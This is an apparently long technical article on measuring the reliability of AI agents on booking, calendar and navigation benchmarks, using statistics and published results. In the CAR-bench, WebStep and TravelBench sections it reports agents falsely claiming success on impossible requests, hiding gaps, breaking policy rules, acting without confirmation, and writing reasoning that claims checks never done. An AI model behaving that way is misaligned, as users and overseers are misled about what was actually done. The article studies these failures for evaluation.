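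A high pass@k is weak evidence for most scheduling and booking work, where each failed attempt may leave a stray reservation or a confusing email. Repeated guessing can also produce a high pass@k. The random agent in the room puzzle succeeds about 8% of the time, so its pass@20 would be about 80%.

### How small slips add up

Agents are unreliable on long errands partly because there are many steps where they can go wrong. If one mistake ruins the run, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step errand 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To succeed 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

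This calculation assumes that slips are independent, but they usually aren't, because one misunderstanding can cause several slips and some requests are harder than others. Suppose the agent slips on 2% of steps overall, but all the slips happen in a confusing 10% of its runs, where it gets 20% of steps wrong. It completes about 90% of runs. Fewer runs fail when slips are concentrated this way, because several slips in the same run cause only one failure.

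The calculation also assumes that the agent never repairs a slip. An agent that notices and fixes half its slips has an effective error rate of 1% per step and completes 82% of 20-step errands. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much repair matters, using Thinkingbox, a test of customer-service and office-support tasks built at Microsoft. Claude Opus 5 averaged 10.4 tool calls and 1.7 tool errors per run, so about one call in six returned an error. If the errors were independent and each one ruined the run, the model would have passed about 16% of its runs, but it passed 66.5%.

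Clustering may explain some of that difference, and a tool error isn't always the agent's mistake. But the comparison suggests that a per-step error rate poorly predicts success over a whole task, at least when the tools reject bad calls. Mistakes that don't trigger a tool error, such as booking the wrong one of two available rooms, are harder to notice and therefore to repair.

### How much of a score is luck

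A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the errands an agent might face, so its score on them is only an estimate. If an agent succeeds at a share p of N tasks, with one run each, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

If an agent succeeds on 60% of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. For the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remain after removing the faulty ones, the margin is about 19 points, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 41% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

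Running each task more often helps less than one might expect. Li and colleagues split the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks + average variation within a task / n) / N

Running each task more times reduces the variation within a task, which comes from the agent succeeding on some runs and failing on others. It doesn't reduce the variation between tasks, which comes from happening to choose easy or hard ones.

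The two agents from the earlier example are opposite extremes. Both have a margin of error of about 12 points on 50 tasks with one run each. With eight runs per task, the erratic agent's margin falls to about 4 points, but the steady agent's stays at 12 because it gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

With 400 runs, a tester can therefore try 400 different tasks once each or 50 tasks eight times each. At 60% success, the first option gives a margin of error of about 5 points. The second gives a margin between 5 and 14 points, depending on how steady the agent is, but also lets the tester measure that steadiness. Since writing 400 good tasks is much more work than writing 50, most testers will choose the repeated runs. Testers comparing two agents should look at the difference in their scores on each task, because this removes much of the variation in difficulty.

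Repeated runs don't correct a wrong answer key, and they can make random faults in the test more damaging. If a simulated user spoils 8% of runs, roughly the error rate that Lu and colleagues found in ToolSandbox, a perfect agent would score 92% on average, but its pass^8 would be 0.92⁸, or 51%. A tester who reports pass^k should therefore check a sample of the tasks that the agent passed in every run but one, because a fault in the test may have caused the single failure.

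### The Princeton measures

Pass^k measures whether the result is the same each time, but users care about other kinds of reliability too. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making define reliability, then drew up 12 measures for agents under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The previous section gave some average scores for these. The table shows how the main measures work. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

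| Property | What the tester does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Runs each task several times | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Same path | Compares the kinds of action in each pair of runs, and their order | 1 minus the average difference |
| Same cost | Compares resources such as money, time and number of calls | Falls as the variation grows relative to the average |
| Faults | Makes tools time out or return errors | Success with faults divided by success without, up to 1 |
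| Changed formats | Renames arguments and changes things like date formats | The same ratio |
| Rewording | Paraphrases the request | The same ratio |
| Predictability | Asks the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Severity of failures | Has a language model look for broken rules and grade each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 1 minus (share of runs with a broken rule × average severity in those runs) |

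The predictability score penalises confident mistakes heavily because it squares the gap between confidence and outcome. A failure at 90% confidence counts as 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 60% confidence. A separate measure, calibration, measures whether the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Another, discrimination, measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always says 70% and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user decide which bookings to check.

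The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out severity because an average can make a rare disaster hard to see, but their severity score has the same weakness. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of its runs still scores 0.99.

A small test may also miss rare but serious errors. If an agent makes none in 130 independent runs, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater if the 130 runs consist of 26 tasks run five times each, because runs of the same task aren't independent.

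### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound τ-bench airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of every request and, in separate runs, injected faults with a probability of 0.2.

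The study concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but were not much more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to use similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their most common rule violation in τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

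The results page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives figures for 13 agents. Injected faults lowered the success ratio below 0.95 for one agent, changed formats for four, and rewording for seven. Surprisingly, rewording pushed more agents below this threshold than faults did, probably because agents see an error message when a tool fails but get no such signal when they misunderstand a request. With only 26 tasks, some of the differences may also be chance. Capping the ratio at 1 adds to this problem because it hides gains due to chance but not losses.

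The main finding depends partly on how the overall reliability score is calculated. Across the 13 agents, accuracy ranged from 32.1% to 83.1%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.68 to 0.88. Every agent scored at least 0.82 for using the same kinds of action and at least 0.77 for using similar resources. Overall reliability is an average that includes these two scores, so it can't rise as steeply as accuracy when even the weakest agents do well on them.

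Outcome consistency ranged more widely, from 0.31 to 0.77, and didn't follow accuracy closely. One agent succeeded in 78.5% of its runs but scored 0.50 for consistency, while another succeeded in only 32.1% and scored 0.69, mostly by failing the same tasks every time. This supports the claim that accuracy and consistency are separate, but it also makes a consistency score hard to interpret alone.

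The number of runs also affects the outcome consistency score. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and chance can make the split even more uneven. Scores from five runs therefore shouldn't be compared with scores from 20.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss several objections themselves:

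- A perfect agent would be perfectly reliable, so it may seem enough to improve accuracy. They reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.
- Consistency isn't always desirable. A tool for brainstorming should give different answers each time, and they suggest leaving out the measures that don't suit the purpose.
- They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero where they could. Agents may need a higher setting to do their best work, so the measured reliability may be too high. Reasoning models don't allow this setting, so those models ran with their defaults.
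- Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Nobody has yet agreed on the normal conditions for an AI agent, or on what counts as a failure, so the researchers call their measures a working version.

The last objection seems the most important for anyone using these scores to approve an agent. The measures can show that one agent is more consistent than another on 26 airline requests, but a company that wants to estimate how many bookings will go wrong next month needs to test the agent on a sample of its own requests.

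### τ-bench scores in 2024 and 2026

When Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in June 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run. According to Sierra, it completed about 25% of them eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

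By 2026, the best models regularly scored above 80% in a single run on the airline, shop and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench reports that text agents that reason before replying scored about 85%. Some of the rise since 2024 comes from repairs to faulty tasks. A single-run score also doesn't show how often the same models would succeed eight times in a row.

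τ³-bench also has a harder set of banking tasks. The agent has to search 698 internal documents for the right policy, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. A task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. These are Sierra's results for its best model at two dates:

| Date | Model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
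| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Pass^4 rose from about 36% of the pass^1 score in March to 55% in May, so reliability on this test improved proportionally more than accuracy. This doesn't contradict the Princeton result from Rabanser and colleagues, which covers more models and a longer period, but it shows that the pattern they found doesn't always hold.

Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty. Even when Sierra gave agents the right documents at the start, the best single-run score in March was about 40%.

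At the start of December 2026, the top three models on the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, were Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores are too close to rank the three. Artificial Analysis gives only one score per model, so it is unclear whether each model solves the same half of the tasks every time.

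### Twenty runs per task in Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox, from August 2026, gives a much better view of recent models' reliability. It has 507 tasks in five areas: retail, travel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempts every task 20 times, or 10,140 runs per model. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final database. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message.

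For some of the models, the table shows how many of the 507 tasks each one passed in all 20 runs, in only some runs, and in none.

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
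| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra behaves much like the steady agent, and Kimi K3 much like the erratic one. Their averages are less than a point apart, but GPT-6 Astra gave the same result all 20 times on 75% of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on only 20%. Kimi K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model. GPT-6 Astra is still the better choice for unattended work, even though it failed 147 tasks every time.

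Most of those 147 tasks are possible. There were only 31 tasks that Kimi K3 never solved, so it solved at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra always failed. A capable model that fails a solvable task in all 20 runs is probably making the same decision each time, such as applying a policy more strictly than the answer key. These tasks are good candidates for the checks in the previous section.

GPT-6 Astra also differs from the pattern in the Princeton results. It scored 7 points lower on average than the older GPT-5.4 but passed all 20 runs on almost twice as many tasks, so reliability can improve even when accuracy falls.

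Repeated runs may do little to reduce sampling error. With one run per task, the same two models, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, would both have had a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Twenty runs per task reduced Kimi K3's margin to 3.0 points but GPT-6 Astra's only to 4.0, because GPT-6 Astra's results hardly varied between runs.

Rankings also changed between areas. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 80.7% of the time on retail tasks but 50.0% on the 104 travel-booking tasks, while GPT-5.4 dropped only 8 points, to 68.1%. Booking tasks take 8.8 actions on average, compared with 4.4 for retail, but GPT-5.4's smaller drop means that task length doesn't explain all of Claude Opus 5's.

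Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the power 20, the shortcut described earlier. They chose it because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to compare. The shortcut gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 (0.95²⁰), so their pass^20 for Kimi K3 is 17.6%, although it passed all 20 runs on only 13.4% of tasks. For Claude Opus 5, their figure of 47.53% is exactly the share of tasks it passed every time. The shortcut should give a higher figure if the model passed nearly all runs on any of the 160 tasks with mixed results. Their pass^20 column may therefore combine two methods, and the counts in the table above are a safer comparison.

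Some of the variation in Thinkingbox comes from its simulated user. When two other models checked 19,390 of the user's replies, they marked 6.3% as containing an unsupported claim or a contradiction. In a sample of those marks, human reviewers agreed with only about half, so the true rate is probably lower. The share of marked replies ranged from 0.4% to 24% depending on the agent, which may make the test less fair to some models than others.

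Thinkingbox also counts a run as unsuccessful when it hits a technical problem, such as a failed connection to the model. If 1% of runs failed this way at random, a perfect agent would still average 99% success, but it would pass all 20 runs on only about 82% of tasks. It would be better to repeat those runs and report how many there were.

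## Finding out why agents fail at scheduling, navigation and booking

Running a task twenty times can show that an agent fails it every time, but not why. An agent that books the wrong room because it never opened the advisor's calendar needs a different fix from one that read the calendar and booked over a meeting anyway. The transcript is usually enough to tell the two apart.

### From a failed run to its cause

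The tester should first rule out a wrong answer key or a mistake by the simulated user. The tester should then start with the agent's first wrong write action, because later errors often result from it.

1. List the agent's write actions in order and compare them with the answer key. Stop at the first one that isn't in the key or has a wrong argument. If the agent left out a necessary action, stop where it moved on without it.
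2. Work out which facts the agent needed at that point. If nothing it had read contained them, it lacked information. Check whether a tool or the user could have supplied them.
3. If the agent had the facts, compare them with the call. A call that contradicts them means that the agent misread something or reasoned badly.
4. If the call fits the facts, look for a rule that forbade it, such as one requiring the user's consent.
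5. Compare what the agent told the user with the final world state. A false report can accompany any of the other faults, so record it separately.

If the agent has passed the same task in another run, comparing the two runs can make the mistake faster to find. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison with WebStep, a set of 10 simulated websites and 1,800 tasks. The agent clicks and types on ordinary-looking pages, while the program underneath records each meaningful step, such as opening an event or applying a filter. The program then finds the last state that a successful run and a failed run had in common. The likely mistake is the step the agent took next in the failed run.

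When the failed run took a wrong turn at that point, the agent had most often opened the wrong item's page. When it finished too early, the agent had most often skipped opening an item's details or looking at another page. The method can still point to the wrong place, for example if the agent misread a date on a page that both runs visited but the runs only separated several steps later.

### A change of destination, worked through

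A transcript that Kirmayr and colleagues published from CAR-bench, their test of in-car assistants, shows how the procedure works. The driver wants the agent, GPT-5, to change the destination to Barcelona and find a restaurant there. The policy requires the agent to present alternative routes.

1. The agent looks up Barcelona, the routes and some restaurants. (The published transcript is shortened and omits these calls, but the agent's later message contains the results.)
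2. It calls `navigation_replace_final_destination` with the ID of Barcelona and the ID of one route.
3. It tells the driver that it is taking the fastest route, which is about 595 km, takes 7 hours 36 minutes and has no tolls. It names two restaurants that are open and asks which one the driver wants.

The first wrong write action is the change of destination in step 2. The agent knew the route's length, duration and tolls, and nothing suggests that it misread them. It didn't know which route the driver preferred, but it could have found out by following the policy. It also reported its actions truthfully. The fault is therefore a broken rule, which is how Kirmayr and colleagues classify it.

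Kirmayr and colleagues think GPT-5 broke the rule about offering a choice of routes so that it could get on with the rest of its plan. The policy may also have confused it, because another passage makes the fastest route the default for trips with several stops. A tester could check this by removing that passage and running the task again. If the agent then offers the routes, the passage caused the failure.

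Other CAR-bench transcripts show different faults. The last one is from GPT-4.1 and the rest are from GPT-5.

| Fault | What the agent did | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Acted without information | Found no stored preference for the fan speed and chose level 1 without asking | Neither the driver nor any tool had given a speed |
| Reasoned badly | Saw air going to the windscreen, head and feet, then sent it only to the windscreen | The rule for defrosting only says that the airflow must include the windscreen |
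| Filled in a field wrongly | Put 2025 in the month field when reading the calendar | The call fails |
| Hid a gap | Turned on the air conditioning and closed one window, without saying that another window's position was unknown | The policy requires closing every window that is more than 20% open |
| Reported a false success | Said that the sunshade was open, although it had no tool for opening it | Every call is to the sunroof |

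The calendar error happened in a read action, so a search for wrong writes would miss it. The error matters only if the agent fails to correct the call, in which case it shows up later as missing information.

### Normal, ambiguous and impossible requests

Navigation in CAR-bench is difficult because the tools depend on each other. Suppose a driver wants to go to Paris instead and charge the car when the battery reaches 20%. The agent has to work out how far the car will get, find chargers near that point, look up the routes, replace the destination and add the charger as a stop. It also has to notice that navigation is already running, because the policy then forbids it from using the tool that starts a new route. The simulated world contains 48 European cities, over 130,000 places and 1.7 million routes, plus 100 calendar entries whose locations the agent can navigate to.

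The test has 100 normal requests, 90 impossible ones and 50 ambiguous ones. To pass a normal request, the agent must reach the right final state, look up everything necessary, make valid calls and follow all 19 policy rules. It fails if it makes a wrong change, even if it then corrects it, since a window that opens unexpectedly could distract the driver.

Kirmayr and colleagues create the impossible requests by removing a tool, one of its arguments or part of its output from a normal task. The agent passes if it admits what it can't do. For the ambiguous requests, it must first check the rules, the driver's stored preferences and the state of the car, and ask the driver only if more than one valid option remains. It fails if it guesses or asks unnecessarily.

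Each cell below gives the single-run success rate, followed by the share of tasks the model passed in all three runs (pass^3).

| Model | Normal | Impossible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% / 80% | 59% / 48% | 58% / 46% |
| GPT-5 | 76% / 66% | 74% / 60% | 46% / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% / 61% | 74% / 57% | 56% / 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% / 67% | 63% / 52% | 56% / 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% / 63% | 60% / 46% | 42% / 32% |
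| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 67% / 59% | 56% / 41% | 38% / 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% / 57% | 39% / 31% | 34% / 22% |
| Qwen3 32B (thinking) | 62% / 45% | 43% / 27% | 42% / 22% |

No model passed even half of the ambiguous tasks in all three runs. GPT-5 passed 68% of them at least once but only 36% in all three, so for about a third of the tasks it could find the right approach but didn't always use it.

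Kirmayr and colleagues examined failed runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to find the causes. Acting too soon accounted for about 80% of GPT-5's persistent failures on normal requests and about 90% of its failures on ambiguous ones. The policy required checking the weather before opening the sunroof, and GPT-5 did this in some runs but not in others. An agent that follows a rule some of the time has evidently understood it, so explaining the rule again may not help much.

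Some of the inconsistency came from the simulated driver. When the researchers inspected five runs of every task with GPT-5, they found that the simulated driver was the only reason GPT-5 didn't pass all five runs on 6 normal tasks, 8 impossible ones and 4 ambiguous ones. This lowered GPT-5's pass^5 by 6 to 9 percentage points.

### Claiming to have done the impossible

GPT-4.1 failed 61% of its single attempts at CAR-bench's impossible requests, and GPT-5 failed 26%. These failures include more than false claims, because an agent could also fail by breaking an unrelated rule. In the failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed, GPT-4.1 falsely reported success about 40% of the time. GPT-5 more often hid a gap, as it did with the window, in about 70% of its analysed failures.

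If those shares applied to all the failures, GPT-4.1 would have reported a false success in about 24% of its attempts, and GPT-5 would have hidden a gap in about 18%. These are rough estimates because the researchers analysed only tasks that a model had passed zero, one or four times out of five.

TravelBench also has 100 infeasible requests from real users, each lacking a necessary tool, essential context or a clear purpose. Cheng and colleagues told the agents to output a fixed tag when they couldn't do something. The success rates below are for models from 2025, averaged over three runs.

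| Model | Infeasible requests recognised |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 94% |
| Qwen-Plus | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% |

Cheng and colleagues chose the requests by having GPT-5.1, Qwen-Plus and a thinking version of Qwen3 235B label each one as feasible or not, and keeping those that all three labelled infeasible. So Qwen3 235B had apparently recognised all 100 as infeasible when labelling was its only task, but it flagged only about half of them when working as an agent. Its main problem seems to be that it doesn't check whether a request is feasible.

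The high scores call for some caution because an agent that always output the tag would score 100%, and TravelBench has no matching set of nearly identical requests that the agent should carry out. Kimi K2's September version had the best score here but was well behind GPT-5.1 on the feasible tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the reverse pattern, with the best results on the feasible tasks.

Thinking models did worse than their non-thinking counterparts in TravelBench, but thinking helped in CAR-bench. This may be partly because TravelBench accepts the tag only in the agent's first response, while a CAR-bench agent can admit the problem later in the conversation.

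GPT-4o already had this weakness in ToolSandbox, which tested 2024 models. It scored far below its overall average on tasks where it lacked a necessary tool or piece of information.

### Calendars: choosing the right event

WebStep's step-by-step records show whether an agent failed a calendar task by choosing the wrong event or by mishandling the right one. The table gives the number of tasks out of 180 on the calendar site and, for comparison, on an accommodation-booking site. These counts are calculated from the percentages Chung and colleagues report.

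| Agent's model | Reached the right event | Completed the calendar task | Reached the right listing | Completed the accommodation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 143 | 143 | 168 | 157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 140 | 132 | 165 | 159 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 106 | 94 | 126 | 97 |
| Fara 7B | 40 | 29 | 94 | 56 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 48 | 34 | 92 | 16 |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 24 | 19 | 86 | 21 |

All 37 of Claude's calendar failures, and 40 of GPT-5.4's 48, happened because the agent didn't choose the right event. Both models opened an event's details in every task that required it, but then chose the wrong event or gave up too soon. A better form for editing events would prevent almost none of these failures. The calendar may have been harder than the accommodation site because its tasks rarely call for a search, so the agent has to page through days and weeks.

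Chung and colleagues also count a run as successful if the agent reaches the right item with enough information but stops just before the final action. This is fair to agents that are trained not to finish a purchase, but a user who wanted a meeting moved would consider the run a failure.

None of these tests gives separate results for date conversion, time zones, conflicts or unconfirmed changes. For dates, the clearest evidence is individual errors, such as GPT-5 putting a year in the month field, or GPT-4 working out "next Friday" in a 2024 transcript without checking what day it was. A tester can estimate how much date conversion lowers the success rate by writing each request twice, once with "next Friday" and once with the date in the tool's own format, and comparing the results.

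The same approach works for time zones. If the advisor is in Lisbon and the student is in Munich, 15:00 for the advisor is 16:00 for the student. A second version of the task could put both in Munich, and an agent that fails only the first version has trouble with time zones.

A tester can diagnose a double-booking by checking whether the agent read the relevant hours of the calendar before it added the event. If it did, it either misread the calendar or ignored the clash. Unconfirmed changes are easier to find, because the transcript has no "yes" from the user before the change. CAR-bench, for example, requires confirmation before the agent sends an email, but its published results don't separate this rule from the other 18.

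### Maps: finding all the evidence

*LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 667 map-based tasks. The simulated world covers about 10 square kilometres of a city, with over 3,600 places and about 200,000 social-media posts and comments. An agent might have to find a café where people can play with short-legged dogs, the kind of fact that appears in a post but not on a map. The agent can make up to 30 tool calls.

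On the hardest tasks, the models passed 40.2% on average. That figure combines quite different kinds of task, as this breakdown, averaged from the results for each model, shows:

| Task | One lookup | Several lookups and a calculation | A choice with extra constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a place | 96% | 79% | 75% |
| Places nearby | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Routes | 96% | 30% | 24% |
| Trips with several stops | Not tested | 56% | 17% |

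No model passed 40% of the hardest route or day-trip tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the routes, passing 39%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the day trips, passing 29%. Each group has only 31 to 35 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

Most of the fall in route success comes before the extra constraints appear. To pass, an agent must choose exactly the right stops in the right order, so missing one place means failing. On the hardest tasks, missing information was a bigger problem than invented information. The agents' score for finding the necessary evidence dropped to 65%, from 97% on single lookups, while their score for using what they found faithfully stayed at 86%.

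The agents rarely wrote malformed calls. More often they searched so broadly that the tool cut off the results, or so narrowly that it returned nothing. In one failed run, the agent chose the wrong tag for a place and kept searching with it until it ran out of calls.

Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to stop searching too early and passed only 16% of the hardest routes. But searching for longer wasn't enough on its own. Qwen3.5 27B used more than twice as much text per task as GLM-5.1 and still did slightly worse overall.

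### Bookings: requirements that disappear along the way

An agent can find all the information it needs and still overlook a requirement before it books. In another LifePlanner run, the agent planned the shortest trip between several shops but ignored that some closed earlier than others. Dong and colleagues say agents commonly concentrate on the most obvious goal and neglect the rest.

The tester can trace a lost requirement by noting where each one should enter the run. One WebStep task asks for the cheapest cabin in Chicago with a pool, for three guests from 15 to 19 April. The shortest solution has seven steps:

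1. Search for Chicago.
2. Filter for cabins.
3. Filter for pools.
4. Sort by price.
5. Open the cheapest listing.
6. Enter the dates and the number of guests.
7. Confirm the booking.

The tester looks at step 3 if the agent books a cabin without a pool, and at step 6 if it books for two guests. A missing pool filter isn't an error in itself, because the agent can also check for a pool by reading the listing.

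Some requirements can be checked only on an item's own page. WebStep tests whether agents check that page by adding decoys that look right in the search results but differ in a detail such as the cancellation policy. In a shopping task, UI-TARS put a dress in the basket without checking its warranty, then wrote in its reasoning that the dress had the required two-year warranty. Someone reading only that reasoning would have thought the agent had checked. Qwen3.5 122B reached the right item on 78% of tasks with one decoy and 51% of tasks with three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 99% to 90%.

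The smaller agents often failed after this stage too. GUI-Owl reached the right accommodation listing 86 times but completed only 21 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 23 times, 12 before it reached the right listing and 11 after.

### What newer models still get wrong

The best evidence on recent models is from Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobilePA-Bench*, who tested 14 of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on a simulated phone with 212 tools. Of the 1,705 tasks, 1,040 test the use of ordinary tools. The models' average success rates on those tasks were:

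| What the task tests | Average success |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of things mentioned earlier and of changes to the phone | 87.3% |
| Handling corrections and changes of mind | 81.0% |
| Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments | 72.1% |
| Meeting prerequisites in the right order | 70.3% |
| Recognising limits and recovering from errors | 70.1% |

The best models now mostly keep track of what "it" or "the second one" refers to. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 94.5% of the tasks that tested this, but on only 67.0% of the tasks about limits and errors. Malformed calls also seem to have become rare, judging by LifePlanner. The best agents in WebStep nearly always completed a calendar task once they had the right event.

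Agents still have trouble with prerequisites, the same kind of difficulty as ToolSandbox's low-battery mode, which confused GPT-4 in 2024. The two tests use different tasks, so comparing their results can't show how much models have improved, but a 30% failure rate is high for an agent that will be making changes on somebody's phone.

Using stored preferences is also harder for agents than finding them. An agent can retrieve its user's preference for aisle seats and still book a window seat. In tasks that depended on the user's saved information, the models found all the necessary records 84% of the time on average, but they met all the requirements in only 66% of the wider set of memory tasks.

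The evidence on ambiguous requests is older. CAR-bench's newest model in the table is Claude Opus 4.6, and its analysis of causes covers only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. On identical tasks, pass^3 rose from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 from 67% to 80% for normal requests and from 38% to 46% for ambiguous ones, but fell from 52% to 48% for impossible ones. With 50 to 100 tasks of each type, only the first change is large enough to take seriously. The comparison suggests that a model can get better at completing requests without getting better at reporting when it can't.

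### The model or the software around it

A developer could blame many of these failures on the prompt, the tools or the program that runs the model, and there is good evidence that these matter. In the airline tests described earlier, o4-mini's score depended heavily on the program that ran it, and a clearer policy stopped Claude Opus 4.5 from using workarounds.

In one comparison, CAR-bench changed only whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had thinking switched on. Thinking raised the model's pass^3 from 48% to 59% on normal requests and from 32% to 41% on impossible ones. On ambiguous requests, it raised single-run success from 28% to 38%, but pass^3 stayed at 22%, so the model found the right approach more often but not reliably.

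Differences in software can also distort comparisons between models. In WebStep, Claude received a list of the buttons and links on each page along with the screenshot, while the other agents received only screenshots, which may partly explain Claude's small lead over GPT-5.4. LifePlanner gave every model the same instructions and tools, which makes the ranking fairer, but a search tool that cuts off long results could still lower all the scores.

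Changing the model but not the software also makes a difference. Zhu, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B on 4,000 separate requests in their simulated phone. Its overall score rose from 66.9% to 69.3%, while three test runs of the original model ranged only from 66.6% to 67.4%. The gain is small and comes from a single training run, but it can't be due to a better prompt.

Two 2026 entries to CAR-bench move some of the responsibility from the model to code. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) turns the written policy into rules a program can check. Before the agent acts, 25 fixed checks and a second model review its proposal and send it back if they find a fault. The checks cover whether an ID came from a real tool result, whether the arguments are valid, and whether the agent gathered information and got confirmation first.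 They should catch an error like the 2025 in the month field, and probably many premature actions.

In *Policy as Code* (2026), the model writes short programs that call the tools, and the tools apply the fixed policy rules. Turning on the air conditioning could then close the windows automatically. One program can also make several calls that depend on each other, without going back to the model after each result. That matters in a car because GPT-5 took about 23 seconds per call in CAR-bench.

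In a product, code should enforce any rule it can express. Kirmayr and colleagues expect real cars to check safety-critical actions this way too. But a high score would then reflect the whole system, not the model alone, and the same model might break the rule in a calendar app without those checks. Code also can't easily catch the most common failures in WebStep and LifePlanner. It can check that an event exists and that the user said yes, but not that the event is the one the user meant.

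To find out which part caused a failure, the tester can restore the world and the conversation to the point just before the first wrong write action, change one thing, and run the agent from there about ten times. In the Barcelona case, the tester could repeat the rule about alternative routes in the navigation tool's description, make the tool refuse to run until the driver has chosen a route, or try a different model with the original prompt. If repeating the rule is enough, the developer has a simple fix. If GPT-5 still picks the route itself but the other model offers a choice, the original prompt was clear enough to follow, and the developer should either change models or have the tool enforce the rule.

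## Testing with a running clock and with linked tasks

Most of these simulated worlds pause while the agent thinks, which is why a tester can restore one to the moment before a mistake. In a real errand, a colleague may reply while the agent is still working, and a meeting the agent arranges on Monday still needs someone to attend on Friday. Some tests therefore let time pass while the agent works, or make later tasks depend on earlier ones.

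### Three ways to treat time

The simplest way to handle time is to freeze the clock. In τ-bench, nothing happens in the simulated world while the agent works, so a model that takes a minute per call gets the same score as one that takes a second. This is useful when the tester only wants to know whether the agent makes the right changes. But tasks can't have real deadlines, and the agent can't receive news while it is working.

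In StuLife, the clock advances through announcements. The agent reads a line such as "It is now 8:00 AM" at the start of a task and has to work out whether it should be somewhere. It can't look up the time or change it. Announcing the time this way lets a designer simulate a whole term, and the same calls still produce the same results. However, the agent can't miss a class by thinking for too long, and it never has to decide how long to wait for someone.

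According to *ARE*, the clock in Gaia2 runs while the agent thinks, so a slow response uses up simulated time and a new email may arrive before the agent's next call. The clock stops only between turns, after the agent has reported to the user. To avoid penalising a model for a server outage, Froger and colleagues pause the simulation during each response and then advance the clock by the time the model spent generating text.

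A running clock makes results harder to repeat. The events follow a fixed script, but the same model may respond more slowly when its provider's servers are busy, so two runs with identical calls can end differently. A score on timed tasks therefore reflects server speed as well as the model's judgement.

### Waiting three minutes for a reply

In one Gaia2 task, the user tells the agent to message each colleague they are meeting that day and ask who is supposed to order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent should order one itself.

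The scenario's writer sets this up as a graph of events. The user's request comes first, the messages depend on the request, and the cab order depends on the messages and a three-minute delay. If the writer wants a colleague to answer, the reply can be another event, timed for one minute after the agent's message, however long the agent takes to send it.

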